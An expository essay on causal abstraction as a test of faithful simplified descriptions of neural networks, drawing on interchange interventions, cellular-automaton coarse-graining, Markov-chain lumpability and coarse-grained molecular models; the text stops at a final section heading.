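# Causal abstraction as a test of whether a coarse-grained description of a neural network is faithful

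## What would make a simplified description of a network faithful?

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed model and a simple model of the same system. It holds when the simple model correctly predicts what happens after someone changes part of the detailed system. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) list applications to weather patterns, brains, batteries and epidemics. They propose it as the foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. A network's inner workings contain millions or billions of numbers, which interpretability researchers replace with a short account of what the network computes. The account is faithful if it accurately describes how the network works. An account can sound right, or predict the right outputs, without being faithful.

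### Knowing every number

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers (a vector) by weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The results, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the activations change with each input. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It carries one vector per token through its layers, mixing information between tokens, and outputs a probability for every possible next token.

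*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) analyzes Alpaca, a language model that is small by current standards. Alpaca has 7 billion weights and 32 layers, and each layer outputs a vector of 4,096 numbers per token. A 100-token prompt therefore produces about 13 million activations, counting only the layers' outputs.

Anyone with a copy of the network can read each of these numbers exactly, change any of them and repeat the run. But nobody wrote the procedure the network carries out, because training found the weights by trial and adjustment. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it the paradox of the field that researchers know the parts completely but understand little of the whole. In an introduction to causal abstraction, the Stanford AI Lab writes that people want to know whether a model is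 robust to certain inputs, treats groups fairly and is safe to deploy. Reciting the arithmetic that led to an output explains that output, but it does not answer these questions in a form a person can use.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a chip that engineers already understand, the 3,510-transistor processor of an early Atari games console. They simulated it down to the voltage on every wire, which produced about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second, and analysed it while it ran three video games. When they disabled the transistors one at a time, 1,565 of the removals made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games from starting, and some stopped only one game. The transistors in the last group perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that a particular game happens to need, so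 they are not specialised for that game. The analyses never recovered the textbook account of the chip in terms of instructions, registers and an arithmetic unit. Passive observation does not explain this failure, because disabling a transistor is an experiment on the mechanism itself. The study lacked a candidate description at the right level, with predictions that a removal could confirm or refute.

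### Circuits, algorithms and lists of features

Candidate descriptions of networks take several forms. One is a circuit, a small part of the network that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a circuit in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and a pattern of activity that stands for Texas appears as an intermediate step. The simplified description is that the model goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

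A high-level algorithm describes the steps of a computation in terms a programmer might use, but does not specify where in the network each step happens. Wu and colleagues asked Alpaca to say yes if a price lay between two bounds and no otherwise. One algorithm for the task checks whether the price is above the lower bound, checks whether it is below the upper bound, and answers yes if both checks succeed.

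A list of features is looser than either. A feature is a pattern in the activations that goes with a recognisable concept. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), asking Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese activates the same features for smallness and oppositeness, which in turn activate one for largeness. A list alone doesn't predict what changing a feature would do. It must also specify which features drive which before an experiment can show it to be wrong.

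### Two routes to one answer

All of these descriptions discard detail through a coarse-graining map, a function that turns each detailed state into a simple one, so that many detailed states share one simple state. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) includes an easy case among its test systems, a simulation of individual predators and prey. The detailed state records every animal and the simple state is the number of predators and the number of prey, so many arrangements of animals share the same simple state. For a network, the map assigns groups of activations to the variables of the simple description and translates the values of each group into values of its variable. Activations that belong to no group are unmapped, which amounts to claiming that they do not matter.

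Discarding detail can improve an explanation as well as shorten it. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a trainer has taught a bird to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at a scarlet one. A map that merges crimson and scarlet into "red" discards only detail that doesn't affect whether the bird pecks.

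Which details make a difference is a causal question, and we can state it using a causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each that determines its value from its direct causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces such models to statistical work of the 1920s, particularly by the biologist Sewall Wright. To intervene on a causal model is to set one variable to a chosen value, ignoring the equation that would normally determine it, and recompute everything downstream. A neural network is already a causal model, with its activations as the variables and its layers supplying the equations. The short description can also be a causal model, so we can ask the same "what if" questions about both.

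The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network works like a simple model that computes S, the sum of the first two inputs, and then adds the third. On the input 1, 3, 5, the simple model gives S = 4 and outputs 9. On 4, 5, 6, it gives S = 9 and outputs 15. If the simple model runs on 1, 3, 5 again with S replaced by the 9 from the other input, it outputs 9 + 5 = 14. To test the network, researchers choose the activations that supposedly hold S, run the network on 1, 3, 5, and overwrite those activations with the values they took on 4, 5, 6. If the network outputs 14, that is evidence for the hypothesis. If it outputs anything else, the hypothesis is wrong, at least about where S is. Researchers call this kind of swap an interchange intervention.

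One can picture the comparison as a square. The network's state, with the intervention already made, sits at the bottom left corner. One route to the top right corner runs the network first and coarse-grains the result. The other coarse-grains first and then runs the simple model. If both routes always arrive at the same coarse result, the square commutes. In symbols, with *N* for the network, *H* for the simple model, τ for the coarse-graining map, *i* for an intervention on the network and *i\** for its counterpart in the simple model:

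τ(*N* run under *i*) = *H* run under *i\**

The same square fits a physical system that changes over time, where "run" means "let time pass". In a simulation of predators and prey, one can move every animal through a day and then count them, or count them now and apply an equation for population growth. The square can fail to commute because counting discards the animals' positions, which affect tomorrow's headcounts. If all the predators are at one end of a field and all the prey at the other, tomorrow's headcounts will differ from those of a field where the animals are mixed, even though today's are the same.

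### What a description can preserve

A simplified description of a network may match its outputs on ordinary inputs, the statistics of its internal states, or its responses to interventions. People often treat evidence for one kind of match as proof of another.

Matching a network's outputs is the weakest form of faithfulness, because two systems can produce the same outputs through different steps. Suppose one adder sums the first two of three numbers and then adds the third, while another sums the last two and then adds the first. They agree on every input, so comparing outputs can't distinguish them, but replacing their intermediate values can. On 1, 3, 5, the first adder's intermediate value is 4 and the second's is 8. If we replace these with the values each adder computes on 4, 5, 6, which are 9 and 11, the first adder outputs 14 and the second outputs 12.

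Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms as descriptions of how Alpaca decides whether a price falls between two bounds. All four solve the task perfectly. The first checks the price against the lower bound as a separate step, and the second checks it against each bound separately. The third compares the price's distance from the midpoint with half the width of the interval, and the fourth treats the interval as a single item. The researchers measured interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps of internal activations after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. The two boundary-check algorithms reached about 0.85, which is also Alpaca's own accuracy on the task, compared with about 0.50 when the location in the network was chosen at random. The other two peaked at around 0.72, not far above their random score of about 0.60. The results did not separate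 the two boundary-check algorithms, and perhaps they should not have, because an algorithm that singles out only the lower-bound check may simply be a coarser description of one that singles out both.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw a skull by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour. Visitors to a website bred the first network over many generations by picking images they liked. The researchers trained the second in the usual way to reproduce the first one's picture, and it did so almost exactly. Because the picture shows the output for every pixel, this agreement covers all the inputs the networks were built for. But when the researchers varied single weights, the bred network's skull changed in orderly ways, such as opening its mouth wider or winking, while the trained network's skull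 became meaninglessly distorted. The experiment changed the networks' equations rather than their activations, and the researchers chose which sweeps to display, though they published all of them. Still, it shows that two networks can produce almost the same outputs and respond very differently when their weights are changed.

Statistics of internal states seem closer to the mechanism, but they have a well-known weakness, which is that a state can predict an outcome without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* uses the example of a barometer. Falling air pressure causes both a drop in the mercury and the storm that follows, so the mercury predicts the storm very well, but holding it up by hand would not prevent the storm. Probes have the same weakness. A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property off a network's activations, and according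 to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), probes detect what a network encodes, whether or not the network uses it. The paper describes a probe trained to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of a language model with random weights. The probe did better than chance, though an untrained network has no mechanism for judging reviews. Presumably the activations still carry enough information about the wording for a classifier to use.

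Better statistics would not solve this problem. If the adding network stores S twice and later layers use only one copy, the two copies are still equal on every ordinary run, so no statistic computed from those runs can show which copy the output depends on. Finding out requires changing one copy and leaving the other alone.

Preserving the network's responses to interventions is therefore the most demanding requirement, and it includes preserving the outputs. If an interchange intervention takes its replacement value from the input the network is already processing, nothing changes, and the test measures only ordinary accuracy. Méloux and colleagues also found support for testing interventions when they tried more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems whose correct descriptions they already knew. Only measures based on interventions reliably distinguished right descriptions from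 wrong ones, and only when the interventions also reached the unmapped variables.

### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people. When asked how it added 36 and 59, Claude describes the method taught in schools, including carrying the 1. Anthropic found that the model actually used two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Claude's explanation is plausible and describes a correct way to add, but it does not faithfully describe how the model got 95.

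A newer method, the natural language autoencoder, uses two adapted copies of a language model to describe activations in English. One copy turns an activation vector into a few phrases, the other turns the phrases back into a vector, and training rewards the pair when the second vector is close to the original. For several Claude models, the reconstructions capture 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that this measures whether the English identifies the state, and a phrase can identify a state while being wrong about what the state does. For example, the text might report that the model believes it is being tested when the activation actually encodes the artificial style of the prompt, and the reconstruction would be just as good. The objection is sound about the training score,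 but some experiments with the method also intervene on the activations. After researchers edited "rabbit" to "mouse" in one description and pushed the activations in the corresponding direction, the model ended its line of verse with "mouse" about half the time. This links the state to the behaviour, although, as Šekrst and Geld say of a similar experiment, it does not settle what the state is.

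Researchers define "faithful" in different ways. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, which tests only outputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps also match. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that tests of faithfulness make different assumptions and can give different results, and it treats validating faithfulness as an open problem. Under causal abstraction, a description is faithful if running the network and then translating its state into the description's terms gives the same result as translating first and then running the description. This must also hold when corresponding interventions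 are made on both.

Checking that standard exhaustively is feasible only when there are few possible inputs. Geiger and colleagues work through a toy network that receives four shapes, each of three possible kinds, and decides whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in being equal or unequal. There are 81 inputs. Swapping in one intermediate value from another input gives 6,561 combinations, and swapping in two values from two other inputs gives 531,441, so a computer can try them all. Alpaca's price task, with prices to the cent below ten dollars and bounds between 2.50 and 7.50 apart, allows about 250 million prompts and some 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> pairs of prompts, too many to try even for a single choice of where in the network to make the swap. To trust a description of a large network, one needs either a reason why the square must commute, which would have to come from conditions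 on the network and the coarse-graining map, or grounds for believing that a sample of interventions represents the rest. Physicists and chemists, who have been coarse-graining for much longer, have worked out such conditions for their own systems. Researchers would need to establish what the conditions are for neural networks, and whether anyone can check them well enough to certify a description.

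## When does a coarse description follow the fine dynamics exactly?

A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, that all update together at every time step. In an elementary automaton, a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 elementary rules. The physicist Stephen Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255 by reading the eight outputs as a binary number. These systems are small enough for a computer to check every case and determine exactly when the square commutes.

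In 2004, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tried to replace each elementary automaton, the fine model, with a coarser one. Their coarse-graining map turns each block of *N* neighbouring cells into a single coarse cell, and one coarse step stands for *T* fine steps. With *f*<sub>A</sub> for the fine rule, *f*<sub>B</sub> for the coarse rule and *C* for the map, they require that

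*C*(*f*<sub>A</sub><sup>*T·t*</sup> · *a*(0)) = *f*<sub>B</sub><sup>*t*</sup> · *C*(*a*(0))

for every starting row *a*(0) and every number of coarse steps *t*. In words, coarse-graining after *T·t* fine steps must give the same row as *t* coarse steps from the coarse-grained start. They set *T* equal to *N*. Influence travels one cell per step, so after *N* steps a block depends on its own starting cells and those of the two neighbouring blocks, and on nothing further away.

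There is no recipe for finding a suitable map. One has to guess a block size and a projection *P*, which assigns a coarse value to each possible block, and then test the guess. Many different triples of blocks share the same three coarse values, and all of them must lead to the same coarse value for the middle block. Writing *F* for what *N* fine steps do to the middle block, the requirement is:

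if *P*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) = *P*(*y*<sub>1</sub>), *P*(*x*<sub>2</sub>) = *P*(*y*<sub>2</sub>) and *P*(*x*<sub>3</sub>) = *P*(*y*<sub>3</sub>), then *P*(*F*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub>)) = *P*(*F*(*y*<sub>1</sub>, *y*<sub>2</sub>, *y*<sub>3</sub>)).

If two triples with the same coarse input give different coarse outputs, the guess fails, because the coarse rule would have to return both 0 and 1 for that input. Otherwise, the equation holds for one coarse step and, by repetition, for any number of steps.

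### From rule 146 to rule 128

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random, while under rule 128 every stretch of 1s that touches a 0 shrinks steadily until it disappears.

| Cell with its two neighbours | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value under rule 146 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Next value under rule 128 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

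Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained rule 146 into rule 128 by mapping the three-cell block 111 to 1 and the other seven blocks to 0. Under rule 146, a cell becomes 1 only if the triple formed by it and its two neighbours is 001, 100 or 111. Suppose three neighbouring cells are all 1 after a step. The triples that produced them overlap, each sharing two cells with the next. The first triple can't be 001, because the next would begin with 01, and no such triple produces a 1. It can't be 100 either, because the next would have to be 001, and the third would then begin with 01. The first triple is therefore 111, which forces the other two to be 111 as well. So three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row. Those five can come only from seven, and those seven only from nine. After three steps, a block is 111 exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were 111 at the start, which is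 rule 128 applied to the coarse cells.

Blocks of two with the same kind of projection (11 to 1, everything else to 0) fail. The six cells 100001 form the blocks 10, 00 and 01, which all have coarse value 0. Two steps of rule 146 turn these cells into 1001 and then into 11, which has coarse value 1. Six 0s have the same three coarse values but become 00, which has coarse value 0, so no coarse rule can give the right result for both.

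### Relevant and irrelevant detail

A projection can pass the test in two ways. In the first, the blocks it merges lead to identical fine states, and Israeli and Goldenfeld call the difference between such blocks irrelevant. With blocks of six cells, rule 146 has two such pairs, and merging them cuts the number of block states from 64 to 62. The coarse automaton's behavior is then as complicated as the original's, because merging removes only distinctions that the original dynamics would soon erase.

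The reduction to rule 128 discards detail that is relevant to the fine dynamics. In a longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, the two physicists changed one short segment of a starting row into another with the same coarse value. The change spread through the later rows in a complex pattern, without limit in space or time. The coarse history stayed the same because the two runs always had 111 blocks in the same places. They could turn an apparently random automaton into a simple one only by dropping relevant detail. Whether such detail counts as redundant depends on what the coarse model is meant to capture.

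Rule 184 shows how useful an exact coarse description can be. The rule is a toy model of one-lane traffic in which a 1 is a car that moves right if the next cell is empty. Counting the cars in each pair of cells gives an exact automaton with three coarse values (zero, one or two cars). This automaton tracks traffic jams and stretches of empty road without recording which cell of a pair a single car occupies.

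Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 exceptions are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their symmetric counterparts, obtained by swapping left with right or 0 with 1. The number of possible projections grows quickly with block size. There are 65,536 ways to project blocks of four cells onto a single binary cell, and about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> for blocks of seven. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched blocks of up to seven cells on a laptop by abandoning a partly specified projection as soon as it broke the requirement. They searched only for reductions from one elementary rule to another, and found none for the 16 exceptions. How to prove that an automaton has no coarse-graining at any block size remains an open question.

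With blocks of two cells, about a third of the elementary rules pass. This is surprising because each projection has to satisfy far more constraints than it has free choices. A two-cell block has four possible states, and only about one in 16 million randomly chosen four-state automata passes. Israeli and Goldenfeld attribute the difference to regularity, since the eight outputs of the original rule generate the entire enormous table that governs large blocks. They support this explanation with numerical evidence but do not prove it.

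### A commuting square with almost nothing in it

The automaton rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can, given a suitable starting row. Yet it coarse-grains exactly to rule 0, which turns every row into all 0s in one step. The reduction depends on the block 01010, which no arrangement of cells produces under rule 110, so it can occur only in the starting row. If the projection sends 01010 to 1 and the other 31 five-cell blocks to 0, every coarse cell is 0 after one coarse step and remains 0, as under rule 0.

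The square commutes here for every starting row, but the only fact about rule 110 that the coarse model contains is that 01010 never comes back. A projection that sends every block to 0 gives even less information, and its square always commutes. Israeli and Goldenfeld exclude such constant projections, as do Song and Grochow, but this does not rule out the reduction to rule 0.

Reductions like rule 110's are common. Among the rules for which Song and Grochow found new reductions with blocks of five or six cells, more than thirty reduce to rule 0 or to its counterpart, rule 255, which makes every cell 1. Israeli and Goldenfeld also sampled automata with more than two cell values, 10,000 at each setting. As the blocks grew, the share with at least one block that cannot recur approached 100 percent, so almost every automaton reduces to rule 0 at some scale. Magiera and Dzwinel (2014), in *A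 novel algorithm for coarse-graining of cellular automata*, likewise found that the proportion of elementary rules with a coarse-grained version rises strongly with block size. A success rate like 240 out of 256 therefore means little unless we know what the coarse models predict. In a stricter experiment on random rules, Israeli and Goldenfeld allowed only projections that send half the states to each value, which excludes reductions that rely on a block that cannot recur. The success rate still approached 100 percent for the most regular rule tables. So informative reductions exist, but a commuting square does not distinguish them from trivial ones, and neural networks also have trivial alignments.

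### Merging the states of a Markov chain

The fine model need not be deterministic. *Renormalization of cellular automata and self-similarity* (2011) applies the same commuting condition to automata that update at random, where the coarse state only has to determine the probabilities of the next coarse state. A coarse description is closed when the coarse state alone determines the coarse future or its probabilities. The best-developed theory of closure concerns Markov chains, processes that move between states with probabilities that depend only on the present state. A chain is lumpable if its states can be merged into groups without losing this property.

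*Strong aggregation of the Markov chains associated with matching models* (2026) gives the standard condition. For any two groups *i* and *j*, every state in group *i* must have the same total probability of moving into group *j*:

Pr(next state in group *j* | present state *m*<sub>1</sub>) = Pr(next state in group *j* | present state *m*<sub>2</sub>), for all *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> in group *i*.

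Suppose a Markov chain has three states, A, B and C, and we merge A and B into a single coarse state M. If A and B each move to C with probability 0.2, then M also moves to C with probability 0.2, however the chain moves between A and B. But if A moves to C with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.3, M has no single probability of moving to C, because the probability depends on whether the chain is in A or B.

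The coarse past then carries information that the coarse present lacks. Suppose that a chain moves to C with probability 0.1 from A and 0.3 from B, and otherwise stays where it is. From C it always moves to A or B with equal probability. Just after the chain enters M, its chance of moving to C at the next step is 0.2. If it is still in M one step later, it is more likely to be in A, because a chain in B tends to leave sooner. The odds of A against B are now 0.9 : 0.7 instead of 1 : 1, and the chance of leaving is 0.1875. After ten steps without leaving, that chance is about 0.115. The coarse process therefore has memory even though the fine chain has none, as usually happens when a coarse description discards a variable that matters. The condition must also hold exactly, so probabilities of 0.20 and 0.21 break it just as 0.1 and 0.3 do. Working out how much harm the smaller mismatch does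 requires a theory of approximate closure.

When both probabilities are 0.2, the merged process is a Markov chain for every starting distribution, so the original chain is strongly lumpable. A chain is weakly lumpable if this holds for at least one starting distribution. *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* traces both definitions to a 1960 monograph by Kemeny and Snell.

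*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows how wide the gap between them can be. (This is Bernhard Geiger, not the first author of *Causal Abstraction*.) The example is a chain with four states. From 1 or 3 it moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and from 2 or 4 it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. Merge 1 and 2 into A, and 3 and 4 into B. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the coarse process is a series of fair coin flips, so past coarse states don't help predict the next one. But the current fine state determines the next coarse state, which is A after 1 or 3 and B after 2 or 4.

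Coin flips describe the statistics of this process perfectly, but they poorly predict what happens when someone interferes with it. Placing the chain in state 1 or in state 2 gives the same coarse state, A, but a different coarse state afterward. The coarse future of this chain depends entirely on the position within the group, whereas in a strongly lumpable chain that position makes no difference. The coin-flip description holds only because the coarse history gives no information about the position. *Weak lumping of left-invariant random walks on left cosets of finite groups* (2024) calls this situation exact lumping and treats it as the opposite extreme from strong lumping. An experimenter who overwrites part of a network's internal state chooses the position within the group, so a description meant to hold under interventions needs the strong condition.

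Most mergers fail even the weak condition. *A dual eigenvector condition for strong lumpability of Markov chains* (2007) notes that a merged process is usually not a Markov chain, and that the number of possible groupings is huge even for chains of moderate size. There are 115,975 ways to group ten states and about 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> for twenty. As a shortcut, the paper uses the fact that states belonging in the same group have identical entries in certain eigenvectors computed from the transition probabilities. *Co-Clustering via Information-Theoretic Markov Aggregation* (2018) instead scores each candidate grouping by a measure of the information lost.

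Sometimes a symmetry of the system supplies the grouping. In the Ehrenfest model of diffusion, one of the case studies of Rosas and colleagues, *n* gas molecules occupy two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule switches chambers with probability *q*. If *z* molecules are in the first chamber, that number falls by one with probability *qz*/*n*, rises by one with probability *q*(*n* − *z*)/*n*, and otherwise stays the same. None of these probabilities depends on which molecules are where. With 40 molecules, there are about a trillion arrangements and only 41 possible counts, but knowing the full arrangement doesn't improve predictions of future counts. Unlike the field of predators and prey, the Ehrenfest model has no positions within a chamber, so closure here is partly due to the simplicity of the fine model.

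### Comparing two machines

Lumpability applies only when the fine process is a Markov chain. Rosas and colleagues extend the idea to processes with memory by grouping histories instead of states. Two histories belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them form an ε-machine. It is the smallest model that predicts the future of the process as well as the whole past does, and its states always form a Markov chain.

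For a coarse process, we can compare two machines that predict its future. The ε-machine groups coarse histories that give the same probabilities for the coarse future. The υ-machine (upsilon, for "underlying") groups fine histories in the same way, so it can use detail that the coarse description discards. Take the three-state chain in which A and B are merged into M. If A and B both move to C with probability 0.2, each machine has two states, M and C. If the probabilities are instead 0.1 and 0.3, the υ-machine needs three states. The ε-machine needs infinitely many, one for C and one for every length of stay in M, because each length gives a different chance of leaving. A badly chosen merger can therefore produce a description more complicated than the original system.

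Rosas and colleagues define three kinds of closure:

- A coarse process is informationally closed if the fine history adds nothing to the coarse history when one predicts the coarse future. In symbols, *I*(coarse past; coarse future) = *I*(fine past; coarse future), where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another.
- It is causally closed if its ε-machine and its υ-machine match state for state. Every distinction that affects the coarse future is then visible at the coarse level.
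- It is computationally closed if one can obtain its ε-machine by merging states of the fine process's ε-machine. The simplified theory is then a simplification of the detailed theory, as well as of the data.

Informational and causal closure are provably equivalent. For maps that depend only on the present fine state, causal closure also provably implies computational closure. The converse fails for the coin-flip chain. The ε-machine for fair coin flips has a single state, which one can get from any machine by merging all its states, so computational closure holds. Causal closure fails because the fine state still predicts the next flip perfectly, while the past flips don't help predict it.

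A third theorem connects closure with lumpability. It assumes that the statistics of the fine process do not change over time, and that its causal states form a chain in which every state can be reached from every other and the chain is not locked into a fixed cycle. Under these conditions, informationally closed levels correspond to strongly lumpable groupings of the fine causal states, while a weakly lumpable grouping guarantees only computational closure. Algorithms for finding lumpable groupings can therefore search for closed levels once the causal states are known. Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that causal states are hard to infer from data on large systems.

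Informational closure is also somewhat looser than strict closure, because it lets the coarse model use its own past. For example, suppose a process cycles through *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, with *a* and *b* merged into A and *c* and *d* into B. The coarse record is then A, A, B, B, repeating. The present coarse state does not determine the next one, but the last two do, so the fine state adds no further information about it.

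Counting causal states also shows which levels are trivial. Suppose the coarse variable for a ring of cells is whether the number of 1s is odd or even. Under rule 150, a cell's next value is 1 if the sum of its own value and its two neighbours' values is odd, and 0 otherwise. Each old cell enters three of these sums, so an odd total stays odd and an even total stays even. Under rule 60, each old cell enters two sums, so the total is always even after one step. The coarse variable is closed under both rules, but it keeps one bit about the starting row under rule 150, while under rule 60 it has a single causal state and keeps no information. Reducing rule 110 to rule 0 is trivial by the same count, since every coarse cell is 0 after the first step.

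Another case study involves a neural network, though of a much older kind than a language model. A Hopfield network consists of *n* neurons that are on (+1) or off (−1), and it stores a set of patterns in the weights between them. Rosas and colleagues take as the coarse state the overlap between the neurons' current activity and each stored pattern, a number from −1 to 1. The standard formula builds the weights out of the patterns. When one substitutes it into the input to neuron *j*, the individual neurons drop out:

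input to neuron *j* = Σ<sub>μ</sub> *p*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>μ</sup> *Z*<sup>μ</sup>

Here *p*<sub>*j*</sub><sup>μ</sup> is the value of neuron *j* in pattern μ and *Z*<sup>μ</sup> is the overlap with that pattern. The inputs determine the probabilities of the next state, so the overlaps do too, and memory recall is closed at the level of patterns. This is an exact result about a neural network, proved without experiments on it. The proof requires the formula for the weights, which nobody has for a trained network like Alpaca.

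Reading any of these results causally requires one more assumption, because the probabilities in both machines describe the system running undisturbed. Rosas and colleagues state that causal closure guarantees what would happen under an intervention only if the system is fully observed or, equivalently, if its conditional probabilities still hold when someone intervenes. Otherwise they interpret "cause" in the sense of Granger causality, where a cause is something that helps predict an effect. If a record left out the copy of S that the adding network uses, the unused copy would count as a cause in this sense.

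An artificial network is much easier to observe fully than a brain, but even a complete record covers only the states the network reaches on ordinary inputs. An experimenter who overwrites some activations and leaves the rest alone can create a combination that no input produces. The two machines define no probabilities for such a state, so checking whether the coarse model still holds there requires analysing the network's equations or running the network from that state.

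## What do coarse-grained molecular models reproduce?

Chignolin is a protein of only ten amino acids, but simulating it atom by atom takes a lot of computation because the simulation has to include the water around it. *Machine Learning of coarse-grained Molecular Dynamics Force Fields* (Wang, Olsson and colleagues, 2018) used 1,881 water molecules, which brought the total to nearly 6,000 atoms, including the protein and some salt ions. A molecular dynamics program computes the force on every atom, moves each one slightly and repeats. A typical step covers two femtoseconds, so simulating one microsecond takes 500 million steps, and some proteins take milliseconds or even seconds to fold.

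Wang and colleagues replaced this fine model with ten beads and no water. Each bead sits at the central carbon atom of one amino acid, so the coarse-graining map simply copies ten positions and drops the rest. In general, a bead's position is a weighted average over a group of atoms:

**R**<sub>*I*</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *c*<sub>*Ii*</sub> **r**<sub>*i*</sub>

Weighting each atom by its mass puts the bead at the centre of mass of the group of atoms it represents. There is no agreed resolution, and recent protein models range from five beads per amino acid to one bead for every four or five amino acids.

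The ten positions do not determine what the protein does next, because the force on a bead also depends on the nearby water molecules, which can be arranged in many ways around the same ten beads. The description is therefore not closed. Modellers usually require only that, over a long run, the beads take up each arrangement as often as the corresponding atoms do in the fine model. A molecular model that is faithful in this sense reproduces the fine model's equilibrium statistics.

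### Top-down and bottom-up

After choosing the beads, a modeller must decide how they attract and repel one another. A top-down modeller adjusts these interactions until the model reproduces known large-scale facts. According to *Bottom-up Coarse-Graining* (Jin, Pak and colleagues, 2022), the developers of Martini, a widely used model of lipids, originally fitted it to partition coefficients, which measure how a substance divides between two liquids. In *Top-Down Machine Learning of Coarse-Grained Protein Force Fields*, Navarro, Majewski and De Fabritiis (2023) trained a neural network using only the folded structures of proteins. *Thermodynamically Consistent Coarse-Graining of Polymers* (Guenza, 2015) considers top-down models reliable for the properties used to fit them and less reliable for others.

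A bottom-up modeller derives the coarse model's interactions from simulations of the fine model. This is the closer counterpart to explaining a neural network, because the coarse model has a definite fine model to be faithful to.

### The potential of mean force

At equilibrium, a fine state **r** with energy *u*(**r**) occurs with a probability proportional to e<sup>−*u*(**r**)/*kT*</sup>. Here *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, so *kT* is an energy that sets the scale of thermal motion. A coarse state **R** covers every fine state that the map *M* sends to it, and its probability is the sum of theirs:

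*p*(**R**) ∝ Σ<sub>**r**: *M*(**r**) = **R**</sub> e<sup>−*u*(**r**)/*kT*</sup>

If the beads move under a potential *U*, they occupy **R** with a probability proportional to e<sup>−*U*(**R**)/*kT*</sup>. Thermodynamic consistency is the requirement that these two probabilities agree for every **R**. Solving for the potential gives, up to a constant,

*W*(**R**) = −*kT* ln Σ<sub>**r**: *M*(**r**) = **R**</sub> e<sup>−*u*(**r**)/*kT*</sup>

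For continuous positions, the sum becomes an integral. *W* is called the potential of mean force because its downhill slope equals the average force on the beads over all the fine states that **R** covers.

Suppose that coarse state 1 covers one fine state of energy 0, and coarse state 2 covers four fine states, each of energy 1 *kT*. State 1 has weight 1 and state 2 has weight 4e<sup>−1</sup> = 1.47, so the system is more likely to be in state 2, even though each of its fine states has higher energy. If the temperature doubles and the energies stay fixed, the weight of state 2 rises to 4e<sup>−1/2</sup> = 2.43. The last column of the table is in units of the original *kT*.

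| Temperature | Weight of state 1 | Weight of state 2 | Share of time in state 2 | *W* of state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *T* | 1 | 1.47 | 60% | −0.39 |
| 2*T* | 1 | 2.43 | 71% | −1.77 |

A modeller who keeps *W* at −0.39 at the higher temperature gets a share of 55 percent for state 2, when the share should have risen from 60 percent. *W* is a free energy, the average energy of the fine states minus *T* times their entropy. Here it is 1 − 1.39 at the lower temperature and 1 − 2.77 at the higher. The preference for state 2 comes from its number of fine states and strengthens as the temperature rises, but a fixed potential makes it weaken, as it would if it came from energy.

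*W* is more reliable under interventions that act only on the coarse variables. Suppose an external field adds an energy *V*(**R**) that depends only on the bead positions. The weights of all the fine states in **R** are then multiplied by the same factor e<sup>−*V*(**R**)/*kT*</sup>, which comes out of the sum, so the new potential is exactly *W* + *V*. An exact coarse model would predict the new equilibrium without refitting. Heating is different because it changes the relative weights of the fine states inside each coarse state.

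### Approximating it from data

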